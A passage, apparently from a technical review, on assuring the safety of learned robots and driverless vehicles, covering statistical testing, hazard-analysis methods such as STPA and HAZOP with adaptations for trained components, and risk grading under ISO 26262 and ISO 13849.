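Crashes are rare, but near misses are more common. He and colleagues describe a method that measures the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. Analysts fit a curve to the smallest gaps and extend it to zero, the point at which the two collide. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, gives the shape of the curve under certain conditions. He and colleagues caution that these conditions may not hold in most practical cases. The method also misses accidents, such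 as the Cruise dragging, that have no near misses of the measured kind.

**Prior evidence.** The even chance after 1,000 clean hours came from an observer who knew nothing about the program beforehand. Developers usually know something, from design reviews, component tests and earlier versions. A Bayesian analysis turns this knowledge into a starting probability for each possible failure rate and updates it with the test results. In the simplest version, the earlier evidence counts as $T_0$ miles already driven without a death, and the test shrinks to:

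$$n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{p} - T_0$$

If the earlier evidence counts as 200 million miles, the car needs only another 75 million to reach 275 million. But if that evidence should have counted as 20 million miles, the same 75-million-mile test would justify about 64% confidence instead of 95%. For a new kind of learned system, there is little experience for judging which figure is right.

### Provable probabilistic safety

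He et al. propose combining several of these methods in a programme they call "provable probabilistic safety". They define residual risk as a system's expected failure rate over all the scenarios it will meet. They want developers to prove that this risk is below a threshold $\theta$, and to lower $\theta$ as the system improves. The thresholds they cite include one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft and one in 10,000 per item for robots that handle objects.

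They see this as a compromise between simulation without guarantees and a proof that the system is safe in every possible scenario. A complete proof is beyond current methods for complex systems on open streets. Under their plan, developers would prove safety completely for those scenarios simple enough to analyse and use statistics for the rest. For the remaining scenarios, the following condition is sufficient:

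$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) + E_{\text{sampling}} + E_{\text{system}} + E_{\text{environment}} < \theta$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is 1 if the system fails in simulated scenario $x_i$ and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum gives the observed failure rate. The sampling error comes from simulating a limited number of scenarios. The system error comes from differences between the simulated and real machine, and the environment error comes from differences between the simulated and real surroundings.

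More simulation reduces only the sampling error, and even that can require a huge number of runs. In one statistical technique that He and colleagues describe, $N$ independent samples without a failure give a confidence of $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$ that the failure rate is below $\varepsilon$. This is the test-length formula with scenarios in place of miles. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100 million takes about 300 million scenarios without a failure. A simulator might manage that many, but a test fleet could not easily repeat them for every update.

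The environment error is the harder problem. Any real scenario that makes the machine fail but never appears in the simulator adds its full frequency to this error. To keep the error below one in 100 million, developers need to bound how often such scenarios occur, including those that nobody has thought of. Car B's 10,000 hazard types would cause this difficulty. He et al. acknowledge that the distribution of real scenarios is irregular and hard to quantify, and suggest estimating the gap from samples of simulated and real driving. But a real sample large enough to contain the rare scenarios would require the mileage that the programme is meant to avoid.

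The paper sets out a research plan and does not report a deployed robot or car with such a proof. Its list of errors is probably the most immediately useful part. A developer who claims a low failure rate from simulation should be able to give a figure for each error on the list.

### What testing does well

Far fewer miles can refute a safety claim than support one. If a developer claims that its cars match the human death rate and they kill two people in separate crashes in their first 5 million miles, the claim is very doubtful, because cars at the human rate would do that badly only about once in 700 such tests. A single failure refutes a claim that something never happens, such as the claim that a car never drives off with a person underneath it. Once an analyst has written that hazard down, testers can put a dummy where the car's body hides it from the sensors and see what the car does.

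Testing is also good at finding triggering conditions, especially when testers search for them. Huck and colleagues simulated a robot that carries parts around a car factory. Ceiling cameras track the workers, a controller predicts their movements and steers the robot around them, and laser scanners on the robot trigger an emergency stop if anything comes too close. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a program that controlled a simulated worker, rewarding it more for getting close to the moving robot and most for a collision.

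The better version of this search reportedly caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 configurations. It also learned to exploit a gap between the areas that the laser scanners covered, so that the robot hit the worker without an emergency stop. Engineers can correct this design flaw before the robot is used around people.

The search found many more collisions than random walking did, but hardly more kinds of collision. Combined across the different starting positions and scanner settings, it found 62 of 78 possible kinds, while random walking found 59. The reward also had to be designed carefully, because a program that is rewarded at every step may learn to hover near the robot instead of hitting it. The number of collisions doesn't measure the risk to real workers, because they don't look for gaps between scanners.

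Finally, testing can check whether a protection works. Engineers can test the delivery robot's bumper switch without waiting for an emergency, by pushing it into a padded post 3,000 times. If the motor cuts out every time, they have 95% confidence that the switch fails in fewer than one in 1,000 contacts of that kind. Similarly, 30,000 encounters without a miss would give them the same confidence that the network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000.

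If the two protections fail independently, both fail in fewer than one encounter in 10 million. Demonstrating that directly would take 30 million encounters, while the separate tests take 33,000. Testing separately makes it practical to test machines with several protections, but it cannot replace the direct test if one cause can defeat both the network and the switch. Butler and Finelli warn that experiments cannot establish independence at very low failure rates, even for separately written programs, so engineers have to look for shared causes in the design.

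## Finding the hazards of a learned system

Testers can check how a machine handles a particular hazard only after someone has identified it. Safety engineers have several methods for listing a machine's hazards before it hurts anyone. Most predate modern machine learning. Some start from a component, others from an accident, the designers' intentions or a command.

### Four methods

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list each part of the machine and the ways it can fail, then trace the effect of each failure on the whole. For the delivery robot, they might record that a worn brake pad lengthens the stopping distance. FMEA is thorough at finding hardware faults, but it can miss accidents in which every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose engines had to shut down as soon as it touched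 the ground. Its landing-leg sensors normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention this. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

FMEA also helps little with a trained detector. An analyst can easily enter "misses a person" as a failure mode and trace its effect, but the entry doesn't identify which people the detector will miss, or when.

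Analysts building a fault tree work in the opposite direction. They specify one undesired event and then find all the realistic ways it can occur, as described in NASA's 2002 *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*. They join the causes with "and" and "or". For example, the delivery robot keeps pushing against a pedestrian if the detector misses the person *and* the bumper switch fails. Fault trees can include human and software errors, and they show combinations that an analyst who takes one failure at a time may overlook. But a tree covers only the event at its top, so the team must already have thought of that event. ASEMS Online's *Fault Tree Analysis*, part of the British Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, describes the technique as binary logic. Binary logic suits a switch, which either works or doesn't, better than a detector that gets gradually worse as the light fades.

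Analysts often give each cause in the tree a probability. Leveson and Thomas object that this treats failures as random, and that software failures are not random. As Butler and Finelli argued, random inputs can still make software fail at random, but the probability of missing a pedestrian then holds only for a stated mix of streets, weather and people.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team of experts goes through the design with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "early". They combine each word with a property of the system, to get "more speed" or "no braking", and discuss what could cause each deviation and what would follow. Qi, Conmy and colleagues explain in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* that HAZOP is based on the assumption that problems arise only from deviations from the design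 intent. A team could therefore miss the hazard in the Cruise robotaxi's manoeuvre after the collision, because the car was meant to pull over.

Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts draw the machine, its users and often its makers as a set of loops, in which a controller sends commands and receives feedback. They look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, even if nothing has failed. STPA doesn't yield probabilities, and it can miss hazards that involve a controller or command left out of the drawing.

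Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They are promoting their own method, and their handbook supports the claim only with references to presentations at STPA workshops. The most persuasive detail is that some comparisons used a system that had already had an accident the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause. Qi, Conmy and colleagues, however, consider HAZOP easier to carry out and clearer to communicate.

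### A household robot and a cup of tea

Suppose a family asks a household robot to take Grandma her tea. The robot has wheels, an arm and a gripper. A vision-language-action model turns the camera images and the spoken request into commands, and an ordinary motor controller carries them out. Grandma is in her armchair and a small child is playing on the floor. This example is invented, but it follows the handbook's steps.

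The team first lists the losses, meaning anything the people concerned would find unacceptable. In this example, these are injury to a person (L1), damage to the home (L2) and failure to deliver the tea (L3).

It then lists the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings. "Gripper failure" doesn't qualify, because it names a component and is only one possible cause. Neither does "the robot is carrying hot tea", because the robot has to do that to do its job. Leveson and Thomas also advise against the word "unsafe", which leaves open what exactly is wrong, and suggest no more than about seven to ten hazards. Four might do for this robot:

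- H1: Hot liquid spills from the cup (L1, L2, L3).
- H2: The robot moves too fast to stop before it reaches a person (L1).
- H3: The robot serves a drink hot enough to burn the person's mouth (L1).
- H4: The robot stops where somebody can trip over it (L1).

The team inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "hot liquid must stay in the cup". It can also add constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. For instance, if tea spills, the robot must keep the rest away from people and call for help.

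The control structure comes next. The trained model sends commands to drive, brake, move the arm and open or close the gripper, and receives images and wheel speeds. The family gives the robot instructions and watches what it does. The developers train the model, send updates and receive logs from the robot.

The team now examines each command. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways a command can be hazardous. The table applies them to two of the robot's commands.

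| Kind of unsafe control action | Open the gripper | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | Grandma pulls at the cup, the gripper stays shut and the tea spills (H1) | The child runs in front of the robot and it drives on (H2) |
| It gives a command that is hazardous | The gripper opens with nobody holding the cup (H1) | The robot brakes hard with a full cup and throws tea over the child (H1) |
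| It gives the command too early or too late | The gripper opens before Grandma's fingers have closed (H1) | The robot brakes when it can no longer stop in time (H2) |
| It stops the command too soon or applies it too long | The gripper opens only partway, catches the handle and tips the cup (H1) | The robot releases the brake while the child is still in front of it (H2) |

The braking column shows that the robot may hit the child if it doesn't brake and may scald the child with tea if it brakes hard. An FMEA of the brakes would probably not reveal this conflict, because the tea spills when the brakes are working correctly.

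The last step is to find out why an unsafe command might occur. Take the gripper that opens before Grandma has hold of the cup. A controller chooses its commands using a process model, which Thomas (2018), in *STPA intro*, describes as its beliefs about the process, formed from feedback and other information. Many accidents occur because the process model is wrong. In a hand-written controller, the relevant part might be a variable called "cup held", which an engineer can log and check. In the trained model, any equivalent is spread over the network's internal numbers and nobody can simply read it off. The team can still work out what might make the robot behave as though Grandma were holding the cup:

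- Steam fogs the camera, or the cup hides her fingers, so the images don't show whether she has a grip.
- The images are clear, but everybody in the training demonstrations took the cup firmly as soon as they touched it. The model learned to let go when a hand arrives, and Grandma needs a few more seconds to close hers.
- The developers rewarded quick handovers during training, so the gripper opens early in doubtful cases.
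- The logs count a delivery as successful once the gripper is empty. Spills look like successes to the developers, who then train the next version on them.

STPA also covers safe commands that the machine fails to carry out. For example, the model may keep the gripper closed while a wet handle slips out of it. All of these scenarios can occur without a bug, and most begin with decisions the developers made long before the robot entered the house.

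The analysis leads to more specific constraints, such as that the gripper must not open during the handover until something else supports the cup. Leveson and Thomas recommend waiting to choose a solution until the team has compared several. The gripper could stay shut until a force sensor in the wrist no longer detects the cup's weight, or the robot could always put the cup on a table. A lid would make most spills less serious.

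When carrying a hot drink, the robot must drive slowly enough to stop gently before it reaches anyone. A robot that travels at speed $v$ and slows down at a constant rate $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2a$. If the tea stays in the cup at decelerations up to 1 m/s², the robot needs 50 cm to stop from 1 m/s but only 12.5 cm from half that speed. The developers must also include people with slow or weak grips in the demonstrations and record spills in the logs. A further step is to turn such constraints into requirements that a trained model can meet (see "Setting safety requirements for a trained model").

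### Adaptations for trained components

The team would have missed several of these scenarios if it had left the developers out of the drawing, as most analysts seem to do. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components, most often autonomous vehicles. Only two modelled the development process as well as the machine in operation, and none looked inside the trained model.

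Qi, Dong and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that fills both gaps. It adds control loops for the layers of the network and for each stage of development, from preparing the data or simulated environment to deployment. They tried it on an automatic emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning and compared the result with an earlier STPA of emergency braking. Using DeepSTPA, they identified additional unsafe actions, such as designing an incomplete reward, choosing a wrong training setting, and using a layer that extracts too little information from the input.

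The DeepSTPA paper rates its own method as comprehensive in finding hazards and causes and ordinary STPA as partial, but this is a self-assessment. The paper calls the result unsurprising, because an analysis that models more control actions will find more unsafe ones. It also rates DeepSTPA as slower, costlier and more difficult. The loops for development look like a more useful addition than the search through the layers. They can reveal an incomplete reward, which a developer can correct, whereas the search led to standard remedies, such as more varied training data, that the developers might well have used anyway.

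Qi, Conmy and colleagues had earlier adapted HAZOP in a similar way. Their method, HILLS, has three levels: the whole system, the machine-learning lifecycle and the inside of the model. They applied it to the perception part of an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock.

At the system level, the guide word "no" gives "no action". A vehicle that takes no action drifts with the current, so the hazard is an erratic path. One cause is lost camera data, and a second guidance system that uses sound would help. At the lifecycle level, mislabelled training pictures ("wrong label") lead to low accuracy. Inside the model, unsuitable settings in a layer cause "wrong extracting", which leads to wrong outputs. Qi, Conmy and colleagues call problems at the two lower levels latent hazards, because they can do harm only through the rest of the vehicle. They also added guide words for trained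 components, including "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered).

HILLS is based on the assumption that problems are easier to fix at the higher levels, so a team can stop before it reaches the layers if it has already dealt with every hazard. That seems sensible, since guidance by sound helps whichever layer caused a missed dock. Connecting the levels is harder. The method links problems across levels partly through shared guide words, but Qi, Conmy and colleagues admit that experts may choose different words for the same cause. They also sketch a probabilistic network to link the levels, but its numbers are only illustrative. They do not report how many hazards an ordinary HAZOP of the same vehicle would have missed.

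A simpler aid is a checklist for the outputs of a trained component. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) sorts hazardous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether the developers could have expected them from the requirements and validation. The examples in this table come from that paper.

| | Accurate output | Output with an error |
|---|---|---|
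| **Expected** | A car measures its distance from a lane marking correctly, but roadworks have made that marking obsolete. | Sensor errors that the developers did not allow for make the lane edge seem farther away, and the car leaves its lane. |
| **Unexpected** | An aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, which its training rewarded, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background. |

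An analyst who looks only for failures could miss the modes in the left-hand column, because the component's answer is correct by its own measure. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend the modes as a supplement to FMEA. They also say that developers can largely prevent the expected contributions through better data, training goals and tests, but must rely more on monitoring and recovery for the unexpected ones. A contribution can move from the unexpected row to the expected one, as a missed pedestrian in a black coat does once "dark clothing" is in the requirements. Smith and colleagues do not claim that their list of modes is complete, and they leave out interactions with other components, which caused the spill in the braking example.

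### Instructions without a list of functions

A HARA, the hazard analysis that carmakers use, starts from a list of functions such as steering and braking. The team considers how each function could go wrong in each situation, and rates the severity, exposure and controllability of the result (see "Rating the risk of each hazard"). A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has no such list. A family might ask it for tea today and for the bottle under the sink tomorrow. Even 200 objects, 20 actions, 50 places and 10 kinds of bystander make 2 million combinations.

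STPA avoids part of this problem. The family can phrase its requests in endless ways, but the robot has only a handful of commands, and a constraint on stopping distance applies to every errand. However, the danger of opening the gripper depends on whether it holds a towel, a knife or a bottle of bleach, so the team needs a way to cover the objects without going through every errand.

*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies hazards from properties. It splits an instruction, such as delivering hot soup while a child is playing, into parts and looks up each part in a set of rules written by experts. The rules link "child" to unpredictability and sudden sideways movement, and "delivery" to the need to keep the load stable. A large language model then describes how up to three such risk factors could combine to cause harm. Because many objects share a property, the number of combinations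 stays manageable. Fifty properties give 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, which a language model can work through even though people in a meeting could not.

In the soup example, ARGOS produced a scenario in which an emergency stop avoids hitting the child but throws hot soup over them. A second stage uses the scenario, the robot's physical limits and standards such as ISO 13482 to generate a requirement, in this case a limit on deceleration while the robot carries something hot. STPA led to the same conflict in the braking column above, so human analysts can find it too. The limit would be dangerous by itself because gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance, so the robot must also drive more slowly.

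In another example, with a rose and a balloon, the language model treated the rose as a generic obstacle when its input lacked the properties. It limited the robot's speed near the rose, but thorns can burst a balloon at any speed. When the input included "thorn", the model limited the arm's force instead.

Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios. They compared ARGOS with two ways of prompting the same language model: a plain request for hazards, and a request that led it step by step through the physics. Another language model scored the results, and three people scored a sample of 108 scenarios from 1 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. The human scores averaged:

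| Criterion | ARGOS | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical realism | 7.94 | 6.97 | 7.34 |
| Rare or hidden risks | 7.26 | 6.43 | 5.29 |
| Usefulness for writing requirements | 7.34 | 6.49 | 5.46 |

ARGOS scored highest on every criterion, but it led the plain prompt by less than one point, and the standard deviations were around two. The language model judge gave scores about 1.5 points higher than the human reviewers did. On rare risks, it also rated the step-by-step prompt above the plain one. The reviewers did not, and they found the step-by-step answers repetitive and labelled some of them "Correct Nonsense". These differences matter for the second stage, where only a language model scored the requirements. It gave the full method 7.97 overall and the plain prompt 7.38. Adding the safety standards without the properties did not improve the score (7.28).

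The experiment did not include a human team carrying out a HARA or an STPA, so it cannot show whether ARGOS would find hazards that such a team misses. The scores also measure how good the scenarios are, not what share of the real hazards they cover. Chen and colleagues present ARGOS as an assistant to experts, who still have to write the rules. ARGOS replaces an open-ended list of errands with a much shorter list of properties that people can review and reuse, but that list can also have gaps. If no expert has entered that honey is dangerous for babies, the program won't supply that fact to the language model.

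### Whether the list is complete

No method can show that a list of hazards is complete. An STPA team can check that it has considered all four kinds of unsafe action for every command in its diagram, which for ten commands means filling in a table of 40 cells. But the table omits any command missing from the diagram, and a single cell can cover any number of situations.

A hazard analysis can report high coverage and still miss hazards. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, combined HARA and STPA with a diagram of the states a car passes through on the way to an accident. They used the result to guide 1,880 simulations of evasive manoeuvres at a T-junction. They acknowledge that engineers cannot identify every hazardous state in advance, yet they report 100% coverage of hazards and unsafe control actions, against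 1% or less for traditional methods. Both statements can be true because the 100% figure covers only the hazards on their own list.

One reply is to use several methods or teams and compare their lists. If one team finds $a$ hazards, another finds $b$, and $m$ of them are the same, a common estimate of the total, which biologists use to count fish in a lake, is:

$$N \approx \frac{ab}{m}$$

Suppose the teams find 40 and 30 hazards, with 24 in common. The estimated total is 50, and the teams have found 46 between them, so about four are missing. The estimate is sound if the teams search independently and every hazard is equally easy to find. But engineers who have read the same standards and accident reports tend to overlook the same things. If there are 20 more hazards that neither team would ever think of, the estimate is still 50. Including a nurse who has seen how slowly some patients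 close their hands would probably help more than adding a third team of engineers.

Teams also need a rule for when to stop, and many would stop when further sessions produce hardly anything new. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. This makes it easier to spot missing scenarios for what the control diagram shows, but not a command that the diagram omits. A lack of new ideas is also weaker evidence that few hazards remain than a lack of new surprises in road testing. The rate of new discoveries on the road reflects the remaining risk, but hazards come up in a meeting in the order in which people think of them, so a team may run out of ideas while hazards remain.

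Feedback from machines in use can reveal hazards that nobody imagined (see "Hazards that arise without a malfunction"). But it may come only after somebody is hurt, and it depends on people noticing and reporting problems. If a family wipes up spilt tea and doesn't report it, the developers will have only a log of a successful delivery.

The best reply is probably that the list of causes doesn't have to be complete. A gripper that cannot open until something else supports the cup protects Grandma against fogged cameras, poor demonstrations and causes that nobody has listed. The team can concentrate on the short list of hazards for the whole system, which is much easier to review than thousands of causes. But even a short list can have a gap. The four hazards in the example cover how hot the drink is, but not whether it is fit to drink. If the child asks for "the blue drink", the robot could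 bring screen wash while driving slowly, spilling nothing and letting go only when the child has a firm grip.

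## Rating the risk of each hazard

After listing the hazards, a team has to decide how much protection each one needs. Carmakers use ISO 26262 to rate every hazardous event on three scales and combine the ratings into a grade, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The grade determines how rigorously they must develop the functions that prevent the event.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

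Severity (S) is how badly the event could injure someone. Exposure (E) is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could do harm. Controllability (C) is how easily people could avoid the harm once the hazard has occurred.

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredibly unlikely | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
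| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Most drivers could prevent the harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The standard defines the classes mainly in words, but an annex offers rough figures. A situation that takes up more than 10% of driving time is E4, one that takes up 1% to 10% is E3, and a rarer one is E2 or E1. A hazard is C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could. Exposure refers only to the situation. The team assumes that the malfunction happens and asks what would follow, so a component's failure rate doesn't affect the grade.

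The standard gives the ASIL for each combination in a table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a shortcut, which is to add the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest grade, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, gives no ASIL. The standard labels these events QM, for quality management, meaning that the company's ordinary quality process is enough. For the highest severity, S3, the grades are:

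| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

Each step down in severity lowers the grade by one. The steps can be added because each step in exposure or controllability represents roughly a factor of ten in probability, so adding steps amounts to multiplying probabilities.

### Hard braking on the motorway

Take a car with automatic emergency braking. The analysis runs as follows:

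1. The item, meaning the system under analysis, is the emergency braking system. Its function is to brake hard when a collision is imminent.
2. A possible malfunction is a corrupted signal that triggers full braking on a clear road.
3. The hazard is that the car slows sharply for no reason.
4. The operational situation is driving at 120 km/h on a motorway with a lorry close behind. Together with the hazard, it forms the hazardous event.
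5. The lorry could kill the people in the car (S3), and cars spend much of their time in traffic at speed (E4). The driver can often override the brakes by pressing the accelerator, and the lorry driver may react in time (C2). The sum is 9, so the event gets ASIL C.
6. The safety goal is that the system must not brake hard without cause. It carries ASIL C, which passes down to the sensors, software and brakes that have to meet it.

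If nobody in the car can intervene, the team would raise controllability to C3, and the same event gets ASIL D.

Companies rarely publish such analyses. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) gives a complete one for a vehicle that shields road workers on German motorways. The vehicle follows the workers along the hard shoulder at up to 12 km/h with nobody on board, but a human drives it to the site at up to 90 km/h. On that drive, an electronic fault could apply the brakes. The team rated unintended full braking S2 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which gives ASIL C, or ASIL D if the wheels also lock. Unintended braking at 4 m/s² is easier to control, so it got C2 and therefore ASIL B.

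These controllability ratings depend on the driver behind. Stolte and colleagues assumed a gap of 35 metres, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². If both vehicles are travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s), the follower needs 25 × 1.5 + 25²/12, or about 90 metres, to stop. The distance available is the gap plus the front vehicle's own stopping distance:

$$d = 35 + \frac{25^2}{2a}$$

If the vehicle in front brakes at $a$ = 4 m/s², the follower has 113 metres to stop and does so in time. At 8 m/s² it has only 74 metres and hits the vehicle in front. The follower can avoid a collision up to about 5.7 m/s². Full braking was therefore already rated C3 for controllability with a human at the wheel, and removing the human would not change that rating. The textbook car moves from ASIL C to ASIL D only because its driver could have overridden the brakes.

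### Controllability without a driver

*On the Application of ISO 26262* predicts that the controllability rating will generally rise to C3 at automation level 3 and above. At level 3, the car drives itself but may ask a person to take over. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) adds that existing vehicle parts will receive higher grades than their designers planned for. A brake system developed for cars with drivers may need a new analysis.

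It is less clear whether a team can still count the reactions of people outside the car. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard's definition of controllability as referring only to "the driver". *Architecting Safe Automated Driving* describes it as covering the driver "or others at risk", and the published analysis of the protective vehicle follows this broader reading. In that analysis, if the unmanned vehicle drifts slowly into the next lane, drivers who can see it can easily avoid it (C1), but a lorry driver whose view is blocked by another lorry is less likely to avoid it (C2).

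The rating therefore takes other road users into account, but how much they can do to avoid harm depends on the event. A pedestrian can step away from a vehicle moving at walking pace. On faster roads, other people's ability to control a driverless vehicle's hazards is often limited (*STEAM & MoSAFE*, 2023). A team that assumes C3 throughout is cautious but will apply more rigour than some functions need.

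Designers can also make a hazard easier for others to control. In the first analysis of the protective vehicle, the team rated the goal of staying on the hard shoulder ASIL D, so the cameras and control logic would have had to meet that level. The team then limited the steering angle so that the vehicle could enter the motorway lane only slowly, which gave other drivers more time to react. The goal of staying on the shoulder dropped to ASIL B, and ASIL D applied to the steering limit instead.

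Shinde and colleagues propose replacing the driver's contribution with two ratings. Transferability, T, is how reliably the vehicle can hand over to a fallback system and reach a safe condition in time. Predictability, P, is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. Both run from 0 (best) to 3, and they combine as:

$$C = \min(3,\; T + \Delta_P)$$

The penalty $\Delta_P$ is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A vehicle with a reliable but limited fallback (T1) and behaviour that some road users misread (P2) would get C2. Shinde and colleagues call the formula illustrative and offer the result as supporting evidence, not as a replacement for the official rating. The formula doesn't suit every hazard, since a fallback that stops the car doesn't help when the hazard is an unwanted stop.

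Shinde and colleagues also warn against counting a protection twice. Suppose the car has a second controller that cancels false braking. A team could use this controller to justify a controllability rating of C1, which lowers the braking event from ASIL D to B, and then use it again to meet the ASIL B goal. Shinde and colleagues would allow this only if the controller's availability is part of the item's definition and the team can justify relying on it in that event.

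### An automated vehicle depot

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) seems to make a related mistake. It examines a prototype that moves delivery vans around a depot without drivers. Sensors around the depot track everyone and everything in it, and a central computer sends each van a path ten times a second. The vans also have their own obstacle detection, which triggers emergency braking.

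The team applied four guide words, such as "loss of function" and "intermittent", to each function. This produced eight hazardous events, all collisions with a pedestrian, with causes ranging from brake failure to a lost radio link. The team derived six safety goals and graded them for two speed ranges (below 10 mph and 10 to 25 mph) and for depots with and without restrictions on where people can walk.

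| Safety goal | Slow, restricted | Fast, restricted | Fast, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van detects obstacles independently | QM | QM | B |
| The van's brakes work despite any single fault | QM | QM | B |
| Speed and acceleration stay within limits | A | A | C |
| The radio link is robust and monitored | QM | QM | A |
| The depot's sensors detect obstacles | QM | A | C |
| An emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

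Pandey and colleagues recommend starting with slow vans in a restricted area, where no safety goal exceeds ASIL A. This is sensible because low speed makes injuries less severe and restricted access reduces exposure, whatever the software does.

The two B grades are less convincing. Pandey and colleagues explain that obstacle detection and braking reach only ASIL B because the van's emergency braking makes the hazard more controllable. But emergency braking needs both functions, so it cannot help when either has failed and should not lower the grade for that failure. The reasoning is hard to check because the paper gives only the final grades, not the severity, exposure and controllability ratings behind them.

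### Performance levels for robots

Robot makers start from ISO 12100, the standard for machinery. It estimates risk from the same factors as ISO/IEC Guide 51, including the chance of avoiding the harm. If a control function, such as a protective stop, has to reduce the risk, ISO 13849-1 provides the grade. Designers make three either-or choices to find the required performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest):

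| Injury | Exposure to the hazard | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare or short | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Rare or short | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

A warehouse robot that carries pallets might stop when a laser scanner detects somebody ahead. The robot could crush a foot, and people cross its path all day, but they can usually step aside, so the stop needs level d. If the aisle is too narrow for them to step aside, the stop needs level e.

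These machines never had a driver, so avoidance already refers to the person in danger, and the dispute over controllability doesn't arise. Each performance level also has a numerical range for the rate of dangerous failures. At level d, the parts that carry out the stop must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and at level e, less than one per 10 million.

These figures apply to failures of the control system, not to mistakes a trained detector makes while working normally. The delivery robot from the first section met 200 people a day and failed to brake for one in 10,000. If it works ten hours a day, that is one miss every 500 hours, or 2,000 times the highest failure rate allowed at level d. A robot whose computer and brakes meet level d could therefore still fail to brake for someone every 50 days.

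### How learning strains the scheme

Engineers usually estimate exposure from the way people drive, but a driverless car partly chooses its own situations. If a retrained planner starts taking shortcuts past schools, the car will encounter running children more often, even though the hazard analysis hasn't changed. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) makes this objection to an earlier risk model, arguing that exposure depends on the driving system.

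A defender of the scheme can reply that the classes are coarse enough to absorb most changes. A situation that grows from 2% to 6% of driving time is still E3, and a team in doubt can assume E4. Engineers can also make use of the dependence. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) describes a car that adjusts its behaviour to how often it expects dangerous encounters. The developers first set a minimum average time between accidents of a given severity, $T_{\text{norm}}$. If dangerous encounters occur once every $T_{\text{enc}}$ hours, the highest acceptable probability that an encounter ends in such an accident is:

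$$p_{\max} = \frac{T_{\text{enc}}}{T_{\text{norm}}}$$

If the limit is one accident in 10 million hours and a pedestrian steps out once every 1,000 hours, the car may hit at most one in 10,000 of those pedestrians. On a route where pedestrians step out every 100 hours, it may hit at most one in 100,000, and it would have to drive more slowly to achieve that. Both ratios remain valid only if somebody measures exposure again after the planner or the route changes.

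A second difficulty is that an ASIL sets how rigorously developers must work but doesn't set a maximum error rate. ISO explains that ASILs specify which of the standard's requirements apply. A higher grade brings stricter reviews, analyses and tests, but developers can apply them all to a bad requirement. In the depot, a van must stop if it has lost contact with the central computer for more than three seconds. Pandey and colleagues chose this limit because they calculated that a van at 15 mph covers 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its own sensors, but it actually covers about 20 metres. Even if a programmer implemented the three-second limit to ASIL D, the van could still drive 10 metres beyond the area its sensors had covered. A team could also follow every ASIL D procedure and still develop a detector that misses one person in 1,000.

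Defenders reply that nobody can predict how often a design mistake will cause a failure, so rigour is the most a standard can reasonably demand. ISO 26262 does set numerical targets for random hardware faults. At ASIL D, such faults should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. The defenders' argument is good for hand-written software but weaker for a detector, because a team can measure a detector's error rate, at least for errors common enough to appear in tests. For hazards that arise without a malfunction, *STEAM & MoSAFE* describes acceptance criteria that limit the probability of the dangerous behaviour in a given set of situations. Another approach, suggested by the protective vehicle, is to assign the strictest grade to a simple limit and demand less of the perception.

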